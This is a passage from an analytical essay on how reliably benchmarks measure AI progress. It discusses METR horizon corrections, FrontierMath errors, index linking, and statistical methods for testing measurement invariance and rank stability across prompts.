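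The 3 March correction changed the analysis, not the tasks. METR's software had penalised steep curves, which made every success curve slightly too flat. A strong model's curve drops to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore lengthened strong models' horizons, and it tended to shorten weak models' horizons for the opposite reason. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

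An error of 20% matters most for short trends. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time by about 5%. It doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Opus 4.5, so the same cut lengthens the doubling time by about 15%. The correction made horizons from before and after 3 March incomparable, but it didn't change the record of which tasks each model had completed.

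Even the corrected method lets β differ between models, which is a form of unequal loading. If model A has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6, while model B has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a β of 1, B leads at 80% success, with a horizon of 45 minutes to A's 24. The trend in 50% horizons can therefore differ from the trend in 80% horizons. When METR gave all models the same β, the curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative it tried. With a shared β, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is roughly 8 hours instead of 12.

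METR changed its tests again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks allow the tests to measure higher levels of ability, but open-ended tasks may measure a different trait. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Averaging such tasks with coding tasks could make progress appear to slow because the average would now measure something else.

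### The corrected FrontierMath set

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts and published by Epoch AI. Epoch AI once estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

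Wrong answer keys keep even a model that solves every problem from scoring 100%. If right answers had been marked wrong on every faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 58%. The table shows how the correction would then change three models' scores, assuming the faulty problems are as hard as the others.

| Problems the model can solve | Score on the old set | Score on the corrected set |
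|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 90% | 52% | 90% |

In this example, the correction multiplies every score by 1.72. This preserves the order of the models and the ratios between gains, but a gain in percentage points on the old set isn't comparable with one on the new set. A trend line from the first model's old score to the second model's new score shows a gain of 38 points instead of 30.

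The real errors probably affected models less evenly, so some models will have gained more than others from the corrections. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI also published new scores for a selection of notable models. A trend line through only those scores validly describes performance on the corrected problems, but it can't include models without new scores.

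Broadly similar rankings are little evidence of how models with similar scores compare. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or removed, and each of the remaining 43 is worth 2.3 percentage points. A lead of one problem on the old version could easily have come from a wrong answer key.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers all generations of models, because older benchmarks become too easy and early models score close to zero on newer ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore puts many benchmarks on one scale, linking them through models that were tested on more than one.

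In an invented example, scores are log-odds and each generation improves on the last by 1. Generations 1 to 3 score −1, 0 and 1 on an old benchmark, and generations 2 to 5 score −3, −2, −1 and 0 on a new one. Generations 2 and 3 were tested on both and score 3 lower on the new benchmark, so it is harder by 3, and generations 4 and 5 would have scored 2 and 3 on the old one.

Now suppose leaked items raise generation 3's score on the old benchmark from 1 to 1.5. The gap between generations 2 and 3 is then 1.5 on the old benchmark and 1 on the new one, so the analyst concludes that one unit on the new benchmark equals 1.5 units on the old one.

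| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Level with the faulty link | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The generations are still in the right order, but steady progress appears to speed up by 50% after generation 2, and the error affects generations that never took the old benchmark. A real index has many more shared models, which averages out random errors but not leakage that consistently favours the newer models.

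Linking benchmarks into one index usually preserves the order of distant model generations, but it can distort the size of the gaps between them. Comparisons between models tested on the same benchmarks depend much less on the links. Adding a benchmark can also change the estimates for older models, so an analyst should take all the values in a trend from the same edition of the index.

The size of the steps matters for a prominent claim about Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the result of METR's 2026 study of the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio of growth rates doesn't depend on the unit, as long as the unit stays the same. If faulty links had stretched the recent part of the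 scale by 50%, as in the invented example, the true ratio would be about 1.3.

There is no evidence that this happened. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall estimate was close to a doubling, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low.

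### Ranks and distances in "The Price of Intelligence"

Zhu's study tests how much the links between benchmarks can matter. He wanted to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability falls, which requires a capability scale that covers several model generations. He built one from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks, which had enough scores from both before and after July 2024, served as anchors. Zhu estimated the anchors' difficulties and discriminations first, then held them fixed while he placed the other benchmarks and the models on the scale.

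Zhu had planned to look for leakage by comparing models released before and after each anchor's publication. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so he used the comparison by year of release instead, which flagged six anchors. He then rebuilt the scale without those six. The two versions ranked the 496 models with prices almost identically (rank correlation 0.998).

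The price trend was much less stable. The table gives the estimated annual fall in the price per token at constant capability, from January 2025 to July 2026. Each row uses a different method of handling measurement error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of measurement error | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for their entry month | 53% | 30% |
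| Draw repeatedly from the range of plausible values | 40% | 29% |

The columns differ by clearly more than sampling error in the first two rows but not in the third, which is the treatment Zhu chose in advance. He concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments.

That conclusion is right, but his results don't show that capability grew more slowly than the full scale implies. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and by 1.55 without the flagged ones. Removing the flagged anchors did roughly halve the extra price buyers were asked to pay for another standard deviation of capability. A change of anchors can therefore leave a trend in average capability nearly the same while altering a trend calculated from it.

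Zhu also notes that the flags and the new scale come from the same audit, so the scale can't confirm the flags. He adds that anchors that pass the test may still have drifted. His scale has a rank correlation of 0.930 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models. By his own argument, this agreement is weak evidence about whether either scale has its distances right.

### An audit of the evidence for progress

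Costa's audit examined whether public data can support dated forecasts of AI progress. It covers 62 selected models up to August 2026, so its percentages describe only those models.

Forecasters often relate capability to the computing power used in training. In the audit, only seven models had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, and none of the 35 models with open weights had a horizon. A trend fitted to those seven models leaves out most of the models that a forecast is supposed to cover. The 71 quantitative findings are also not fully independent, because 52 of them came from METR and would all be affected by an error in its tasks.

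Costa also compared MMLU with its successor MMLU-Pro on six models that took both. When he expressed scores as log-odds, the slope was 0.976, so progress looked about equally fast on the two tests. With percentages, the slope was 1.312. For example, if two models score 80% and 90% on one test, they score 60% and 77% on a second test that is harder by 1 in log-odds. The gap between them grows from 10 to 17 percentage points but stays the same in log-odds. An analyst who switches tests and plots percentages would see progress appear to accelerate suddenly.

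Neither result is precise. With six or seven shared models, the comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 23 to 31 shared models. The regression also treats the old scores as exact, which usually makes the estimated slope too small. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options than MMLU, so a slope near 1 wouldn't show that the two tests measure the same trait.

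### Trends that keep their meaning

When the test items and protocol stay fixed, a trend is valid as a record of performance, such as "Each generation solved more of these 295 problems than the last." The usual objection is that nobody cares about those particular problems. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the tasks AI can handle in real research, and that growth in OpenAI's internal data between June and October 2026 was much slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These arguments are a reason not to extend the trend to messier work, but they don't refute the record of performance.

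Using the same protocol for every model generation is also not always practical. A harness built for old models may limit new ones, and the oldest models can't use a modern harness. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

If the items must change, anchor items can link the old test to the new one, provided the analyst checks them for drift. That check can't detect a bias that all the anchors share. Costa proposes retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models every time a benchmark changes, which helps with part of this problem. The models in the panel can't improve, so any consistent change in their scores must come from the items or the protocol. But the panel can't reveal whether items have leaked into the training data of newer models.

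The difference between two model families' trends survives even without good anchors if measurement drift shifts both families' scores by the same amount each generation. For example, if family A's trait mean rises by 0.3 per generation and family B's by 0.1, the drift changes both observed trends equally, so the difference between them is still 0.2.

| | A's rise per generation | B's rise per generation | Difference |
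|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Composite, if item 4's intercept rises by 1.2 in both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Composite, if it rises by 1.2 in A and 2.0 in B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If drift affects model families A and B equally, it cancels out of the difference between their rates of improvement but not out of the ratio, so the composite can't show that A is improving three times as fast as B. When scores are percentages of correct answers, even the difference is unreliable if one family is close to 100%.

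Equal drift is a strong assumption when families have different access to the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the original problems and has the statements and solutions to all but 50. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the 50 withheld ones allow a check. If OpenAI's models improve faster on the other 250 than on the withheld 50, and other developers' models don't, leakage is the likely explanation. But the check isn't very sensitive. For a model that solves half the problems, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could go unnoticed.

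## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the invariance assumption

A sensitivity analysis starts from a conclusion, such as "B is better than A", and works out how large a failure of invariance would have to be, and what pattern it would need across the items, to overturn that conclusion. dMACS measures how far a single item departs from invariance, but not how much that departure affects the conclusion.

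In variant 1 of the running example, B's four-item average is 0.1 higher than A's. If the loadings are equal, the conclusion that B is better is wrong when the items are biased towards B by more than 0.1 on average. A bias of just over 0.4 on one item would be enough, as would a bias of just over 0.1 on each of the four. A bias of 1.2 towards B on one item and 1.2 against B on another would not, because the two cancel. An analyst who knows how the judge marks answers can say which of these patterns is plausible.

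Different conclusions are vulnerable to different violations of invariance. A difference in loadings can overturn the claim that B gained more than A from an upgrade, but a constant difference in intercepts cannot.

### Changing the anchors

The simplest check is to re-estimate the trait gap with different anchor items. The analyst assumes that one set of items works identically for both models, estimates the gap from those items alone, and repeats this with other sets. In variant 1, A averages 5.2 on every item, while B averages 5.0 on items 1 to 3 and 6.2 on item 4. Four items give 15 possible sets of anchors. Taking the unweighted average of the gaps on the anchors in each set gives the following results.

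| Anchors | Number of sets | Estimated trait gap |
|---|---|---|
| One or more of items 1 to 3, without item 4 | 7 | A ahead by 0.2 |
| Item 4 alone | 1 | B ahead by 1.0 |
| Item 4 and one other | 3 | B ahead by 0.4 |
| Item 4 and two others | 3 | B ahead by 0.2 |
| All four items | 1 | B ahead by 0.1 |

B leads in 8 of the 15 sets, and all 8 contain item 4. The conclusion therefore depends on that one item, and counting sets can't settle the comparison. The analyst can look for evidence about item 4, for example by checking whether the judge rewards B's style on that task.

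Some of the variation between anchors is due to chance. With 100 runs of each model, the difference between the gaps on two items has a standard error of 0.2, so two single-anchor estimates could easily differ by 0.3 even if both anchors are valid. The difference of 1.2 between item 4 and the others is six standard errors.

A benchmark of 100 items has too many possible anchor sets to try them all. Leaving out one group of items at a time, grouped by subject, publication date or scoring rule, is more practical. It is also more informative than leaving out single items, because biases tend to affect related items together. If 30 questions leaked, leaving out one of them changes almost nothing. Zheng and Yang applied a similar idea to scores instead of trait estimates when they recomposed a benchmark from low-DIF items.

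The check fails when all the items share the same bias, because every set of anchors then gives the same wrong answer.

### Freeing one constraint at a time

Fitting a new statistical model for every possible failure of invariance takes a long time when there are many groups and items. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* (Oberski, 2013) proposes a shortcut called the *EPC-interest* (EPC stands for expected parameter change). The analyst fits one model with loadings and intercepts held equal across groups. For each equality constraint, the EPC-interest then estimates how much the parameter of interest, such as the trait gap, would change if that constraint were lifted.

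The formula is

EPC-interest ≈ P(A′JA)⁻¹A′g.

Here g measures how fast the fit would improve as each parameter changes, and J measures how quickly that improvement would level off. A lists the parameters that are free once the constraint is removed, and P picks out the parameter of interest. Together they let us predict that parameter's new estimate without refitting the model.

In variant 1, a model that weights all four items equally and treats them as invariant puts B ahead by 0.1. Freeing the intercept of item 4 moves the estimate by 0.3 and reverses the conclusion, putting A ahead by 0.2. Freeing the intercept of item 1 instead moves the estimate by 0.1 in the other direction, so B still leads, by 0.2.

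Oberski tested the EPC-interest shortcut in simulations with two groups, three items and a true trait gap of 0.2, shifting the intercept of one item. With 500 respondents per group, shifts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 inflated the estimated gap by 0.033, 0.107 and 0.301. The EPC-interest estimates of this inflation averaged 0.033, 0.112 and 0.349 over 200 simulated samples, so they were accurate for the smaller shifts and somewhat too high for the largest. With 50 respondents per group, the averages were also close, except for the largest shift. But an analyst has only one sample, and at that size the EPC-interest has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.033 inflation caused by the smallest shift.

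One mistake the method is meant to prevent is giving up a comparison because invariance fails, even though the failure hardly affects the result. Oberski's example uses seven ratings of political rights and civil liberties in 193 countries, grouped by how free their press is. Requiring equal loadings and intercepts across the groups made the fit much worse, lowering the comparative fit index from 0.900 to 0.682. Oberski wanted to know whether this threatened the conclusion that democracy does not rise in a straight line with press freedom. He calculated that overturning the conclusion would take a change in the estimates of at least 2 units for the "partly free" group and 1 unit for the "free" group. Freeing any one constraint would change them by at most 1.13 units for the "partly free" group and less than 1 unit for the "free" group, so he considered the conclusion safe.

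That is a little too confident. In the partly free group, freeing either of two constraints would move the estimate of political rights by more than 1 unit, in the same direction. Freeing both might move it by about 2 units, but the EPC-interest can't show this because it frees one constraint at a time.

The other mistake is to trust a comparison because the invariance model fits well. Oberski reanalysed a study of how personal values relate to attitudes towards immigration in 19 European countries. The model had 17 items and 323 equality constraints on loadings, and it fitted well by the usual indices. But freeing any one of four constraints would have changed a regression coefficient by more than 0.1. All four concerned the same item, one of only two that measured its trait, in Slovenia, France, Hungary and Ireland. The original researchers had freed four other loadings, chosen because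 they appeared to differ most between countries. An item can therefore differ a great deal between groups without affecting the result, while a smaller difference in another item can change it.

The same reasoning makes the EPC-interest a weak test for long benchmarks. Suppose a quarter of 100 items favour B by 1.2 each. Together they raise B's average by 0.3, enough to put B ahead of a model that is better by 0.2. But freeing the intercept of any one biased item moves the estimated gap by only 0.009, so every constraint looks harmless. An analyst should instead free the intercepts of related items together and refit the model.

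*Evaluating measurement invariance in categorical data latent variable models with the epc-interest* (Oberski, Vermunt and Moors, 2015) extended the method to categorical answers, including answers scored right or wrong. Oberski's original article left extending the method to rankings of groups for future work.

### Comparing estimators

Another check is to estimate the same trait gap with methods that make different assumptions about DIF. Three are common.

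To fit a *partial invariance* model, the analyst usually starts with a model with equal parameters, frees the constraint whose removal would improve the fit most, and repeats this until no remaining improvement is statistically significant. The analyst then estimates the trait gap from the items whose parameters are still equal.

*Alignment* skips the search. It starts from the configural model, which fits equally well whatever zero and unit each group has, and chooses the zeros and units that minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts between groups. Each difference enters this total as its square root, apart from a small constant that smooths the calculation, so one large difference adds less than several moderate ones. The table compares alignment with least squares for the intercepts in variant 1.

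| Assumed trait gap | Intercept difference on items 1 to 3 (each) | On item 4 | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| B ahead by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.59 | 1.08 |
| B ahead by 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.29 | 4.32 |

Alignment puts A ahead by 0.2 because that leaves the smallest sum of square roots, while least squares puts B ahead by 0.1.

*Approximate Bayesian invariance* lets every item differ a little between groups. The analyst specifies a prior for these differences, usually a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance. A normal prior penalises squared differences, so in variant 1, if the loadings are equal and every item has the same prior, the estimate is the same as with least squares, with B ahead by 0.1.

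Alignment ranks A above B, as does a partial-invariance search if it correctly singles out item 4, but the Bayesian method ranks B above A. A is better if the bias is concentrated in a few items, and B may be better if small biases are spread over all of them. The agreement between alignment and partial invariance adds little support for A, since both assume that most items are unbiased.

Lek, Oberski and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Measurement Invariance*, illustrate how the Bayesian method's results depend on the pattern of bias. They simulated two groups of 500 people answering four items, with a true trait gap of 0.5 between the groups. When the intercepts differed by 0.2 in alternating directions, a model with equal intercepts estimated the gap at 0.399, and the Bayesian approximate model estimated it at 0.477. The improvement could be luck, because this is one simulated data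 set and the approximate model's 95% interval ran from 0.242 to 0.721.

When all the intercepts differed by 0.2 in the same direction, the approximate model's estimate rose to 0.789. Its fit statistic, for which values near 0.5 are good, improved from 0.269 in the first case to 0.368, even though the estimate was much worse.

The prior variance can also affect the answer, so Lek and colleagues recommend trying several values. In the first case, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the estimate only from 0.477 to 0.447, but the standard error grew from 0.122 to 0.296 because the data provide less information about the trait when the items are allowed to differ more.

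A search for faulty items may also pick the wrong ones. Lai, Liu and Tse (2021), in *Adjusting for partial invariance in latent parameter estimation*, give an example with four items, one of them faulty, and no true gap between the groups. Suppose the search misses the faulty item in one study in five. The average error across all studies is then only 0.04, although the estimated gap in the studies that missed the item averages 0.2. The software calculates the standard error as if the analyst had known the faulty item from the start, so the confidence interval is too narrow.

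Lai and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations with two to four groups. The search worked well when no more than a third of the loadings and intercepts differed between groups. When two thirds differed and each group had 500 respondents, its 95% intervals for a group's trait mean missed the true value up to 83% of the time. When four groups had equal true means but two thirds of their loadings and intercepts differed, the search led to a false finding of unequal means more than 75% of the time. Alignment led to the same error in 8% to 10% of the larger samples. Lai and colleagues recommend alignment for comparing a few groups, and a Bayesian version for groups of 100 or fewer.

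However, the biases in the two-thirds condition ran in both directions and roughly balanced out. The researchers left out the case where most items are biased the same way, because a simpler explanation, with fewer biased items and a different trait gap, would then fit the data equally well, and both methods would produce that explanation instead. The simulations therefore support alignment when biases are few or balanced, but they don't show that it can correct a bias that most items share.

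Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019), in *A Monte Carlo Simulation Study*, were more favourable to partial invariance, finding that it can recover trait means even when most items differ between groups. They recommend alignment only when few parameters differ. According to Lai and colleagues, that study gave the partial-invariance model the correct list of faulty items, used 24 groups, and found alignment reasonable with up to 20% faulty items. The results are compatible because partial invariance works well when the analyst knows which items to trust, and much less well when a search has to find them. An evaluator who knows that certain questions were written after both models finished training is closer to the first situation.

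Pokropek and colleagues also found that relationships between traits were fairly robust to failures of invariance, but group means and rankings could be hard to recover. Lai and colleagues' search likewise worked better for regression coefficients than for means. Checking several estimators is therefore most useful for claims about which model is better.

### Separate verdicts for each prompt setting

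The checks so far vary the assumptions about items. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) instead varies the prompt and checks whether the order of two models stays the same. This method needs no latent trait, so it tests claims about performance.

The analyst first sorts the features of the evaluation into two kinds, before the analysis, so that the results can't influence the choice. A feature is a *replicate* if the reported result doesn't specify its setting and any setting could stand in for another, as with the wording of the instructions or the order of the answer options. Li and Ni use *protocol* for a setting that the result does specify, such as the number of solved examples in "two-shot accuracy". The analyst averages over replicates and reports each protocol separately. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a feature as a protocol, because averaging two protocols can hide a reversal,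 whereas separating them only makes real differences harder to detect.

The researchers tested 15 open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 four-option science questions, and 11 of them on HellaSwag, MMLU and OpenBookQA. Every model answered every question in all 16 combinations of four wordings and four option orders, once without solved examples (*zero-shot*) and once with two. For each question, they averaged the difference between two models over the 16 combinations. The mean of these averages across questions is the gap between the two models, and their spread is used to calculate the gap's standard error.

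Comparing 15 models in two protocols produces 210 gaps, and some would look significant by chance. Li and Ni therefore use *simultaneous* intervals, which are wide enough that all 210 contain their true gaps with about 95% probability. On ARC-Easy, each interval extends 3.5 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2. Unlike the flip rate in *SafetyRepro*, the method doesn't count a tiny lead as a change of winner. It gives each pair of models one of three verdicts.

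| Verdict | Condition | Pairs, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Both intervals exclude zero, and the same model leads | 221 |
| Protocol-dependent | Both intervals exclude zero, and different models lead | 16 |
| Refused | At least one interval contains zero | 33 |

Declining to rank two models isn't evidence that they are tied. If each harness counted as a protocol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would go unranked on Terminal-Bench 4, because Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance.

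The clearest reversal is on ARC-Easy, where Qwen2-1.5B trails Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points zero-shot but leads it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two protocols gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. Across the four benchmarks, pooling protocols this way yields a single winner in 15 of the 16 protocol-dependent pairs.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are much less varied than their number suggests. On ARC-Easy, Llama's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included two examples, while the gaps imply that Qwen2-1.5B stayed between 84% and 85%. The format of the examples caused Llama's drop. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat instead of placing them in the question, its accuracy returned to 89%. The label "two-shot" is therefore too vague, because two versions of the protocol can produce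 different winners. Li and Ni ran this control only on ARC-Easy, so it is unknown whether the format explains the reversals on the other benchmarks.

Keeping protocols separate identifies fewer winners than pooling them. In simulated benchmarks where the order of models was stable across protocols, the method certified the correct winner for 89.5% of pairs, while pooling found a winner for nearly all of them. For near ties, the rates were 4.5% and 33.3%. But when the simulated order reversed between protocols, pooling produced a false overall winner 64.6% of the time, and separate analysis never did.

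The guarantee covers only the prompts in the grid and does not extend to other harnesses. It assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool and that every model is scored in the same way. After fixing the verdicts, Li and Ni wrote and tested four more wordings for ARC-Easy, and one of the 93 certified results reversed. That is encouraging, but the new prompts kept the same multiple-choice format, and Li and Ni did not test other harnesses or closed models.

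A certified result can also come from DIF. If many of the answers leaked into B's training data, B will probably lead under every wording and with any number of examples.

Li and Ni also examined dividing correlations by the square root of the scores' estimated reliabilities, a correction that matters when comparing correlations. They correlated two measures of how hard images are to learn, separately for 100 classes of images, using two training runs. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time with 50 respondents. With 500, it cut the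 mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Researchers who follow this rule when comparing a few dozen AI models would often have to leave their correlations uncorrected.

### What each method can rule out

| Method | What it needs | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the anchors | Scores on each item and several plausible anchors | That the conclusion depends on one item or one of the groups tested | A bias that all the anchors share |
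| EPC-interest | A fitted invariance model, with enough sound constraints left to define the trait's scale | That freeing any single constraint would overturn the conclusion, apart from errors of approximation and chance | Several biases acting together, or one bias common to all items |
| Comparing partial invariance, alignment and approximate Bayesian estimates | Enough respondents to fit all three models | That the conclusion depends on whether DIF is concentrated in a few items or spread over many | Errors in an assumption that all three make, such as that most items are not biased in the same direction |
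| Li and Ni's separate verdicts | The same items, prompt grid and scoring for every model, fixed in advance | That the order reverses between the protocols tested, or that the lead comes from chance in the choice of items | Reversals under other prompts or harnesses, and DIF that is present in every protocol |
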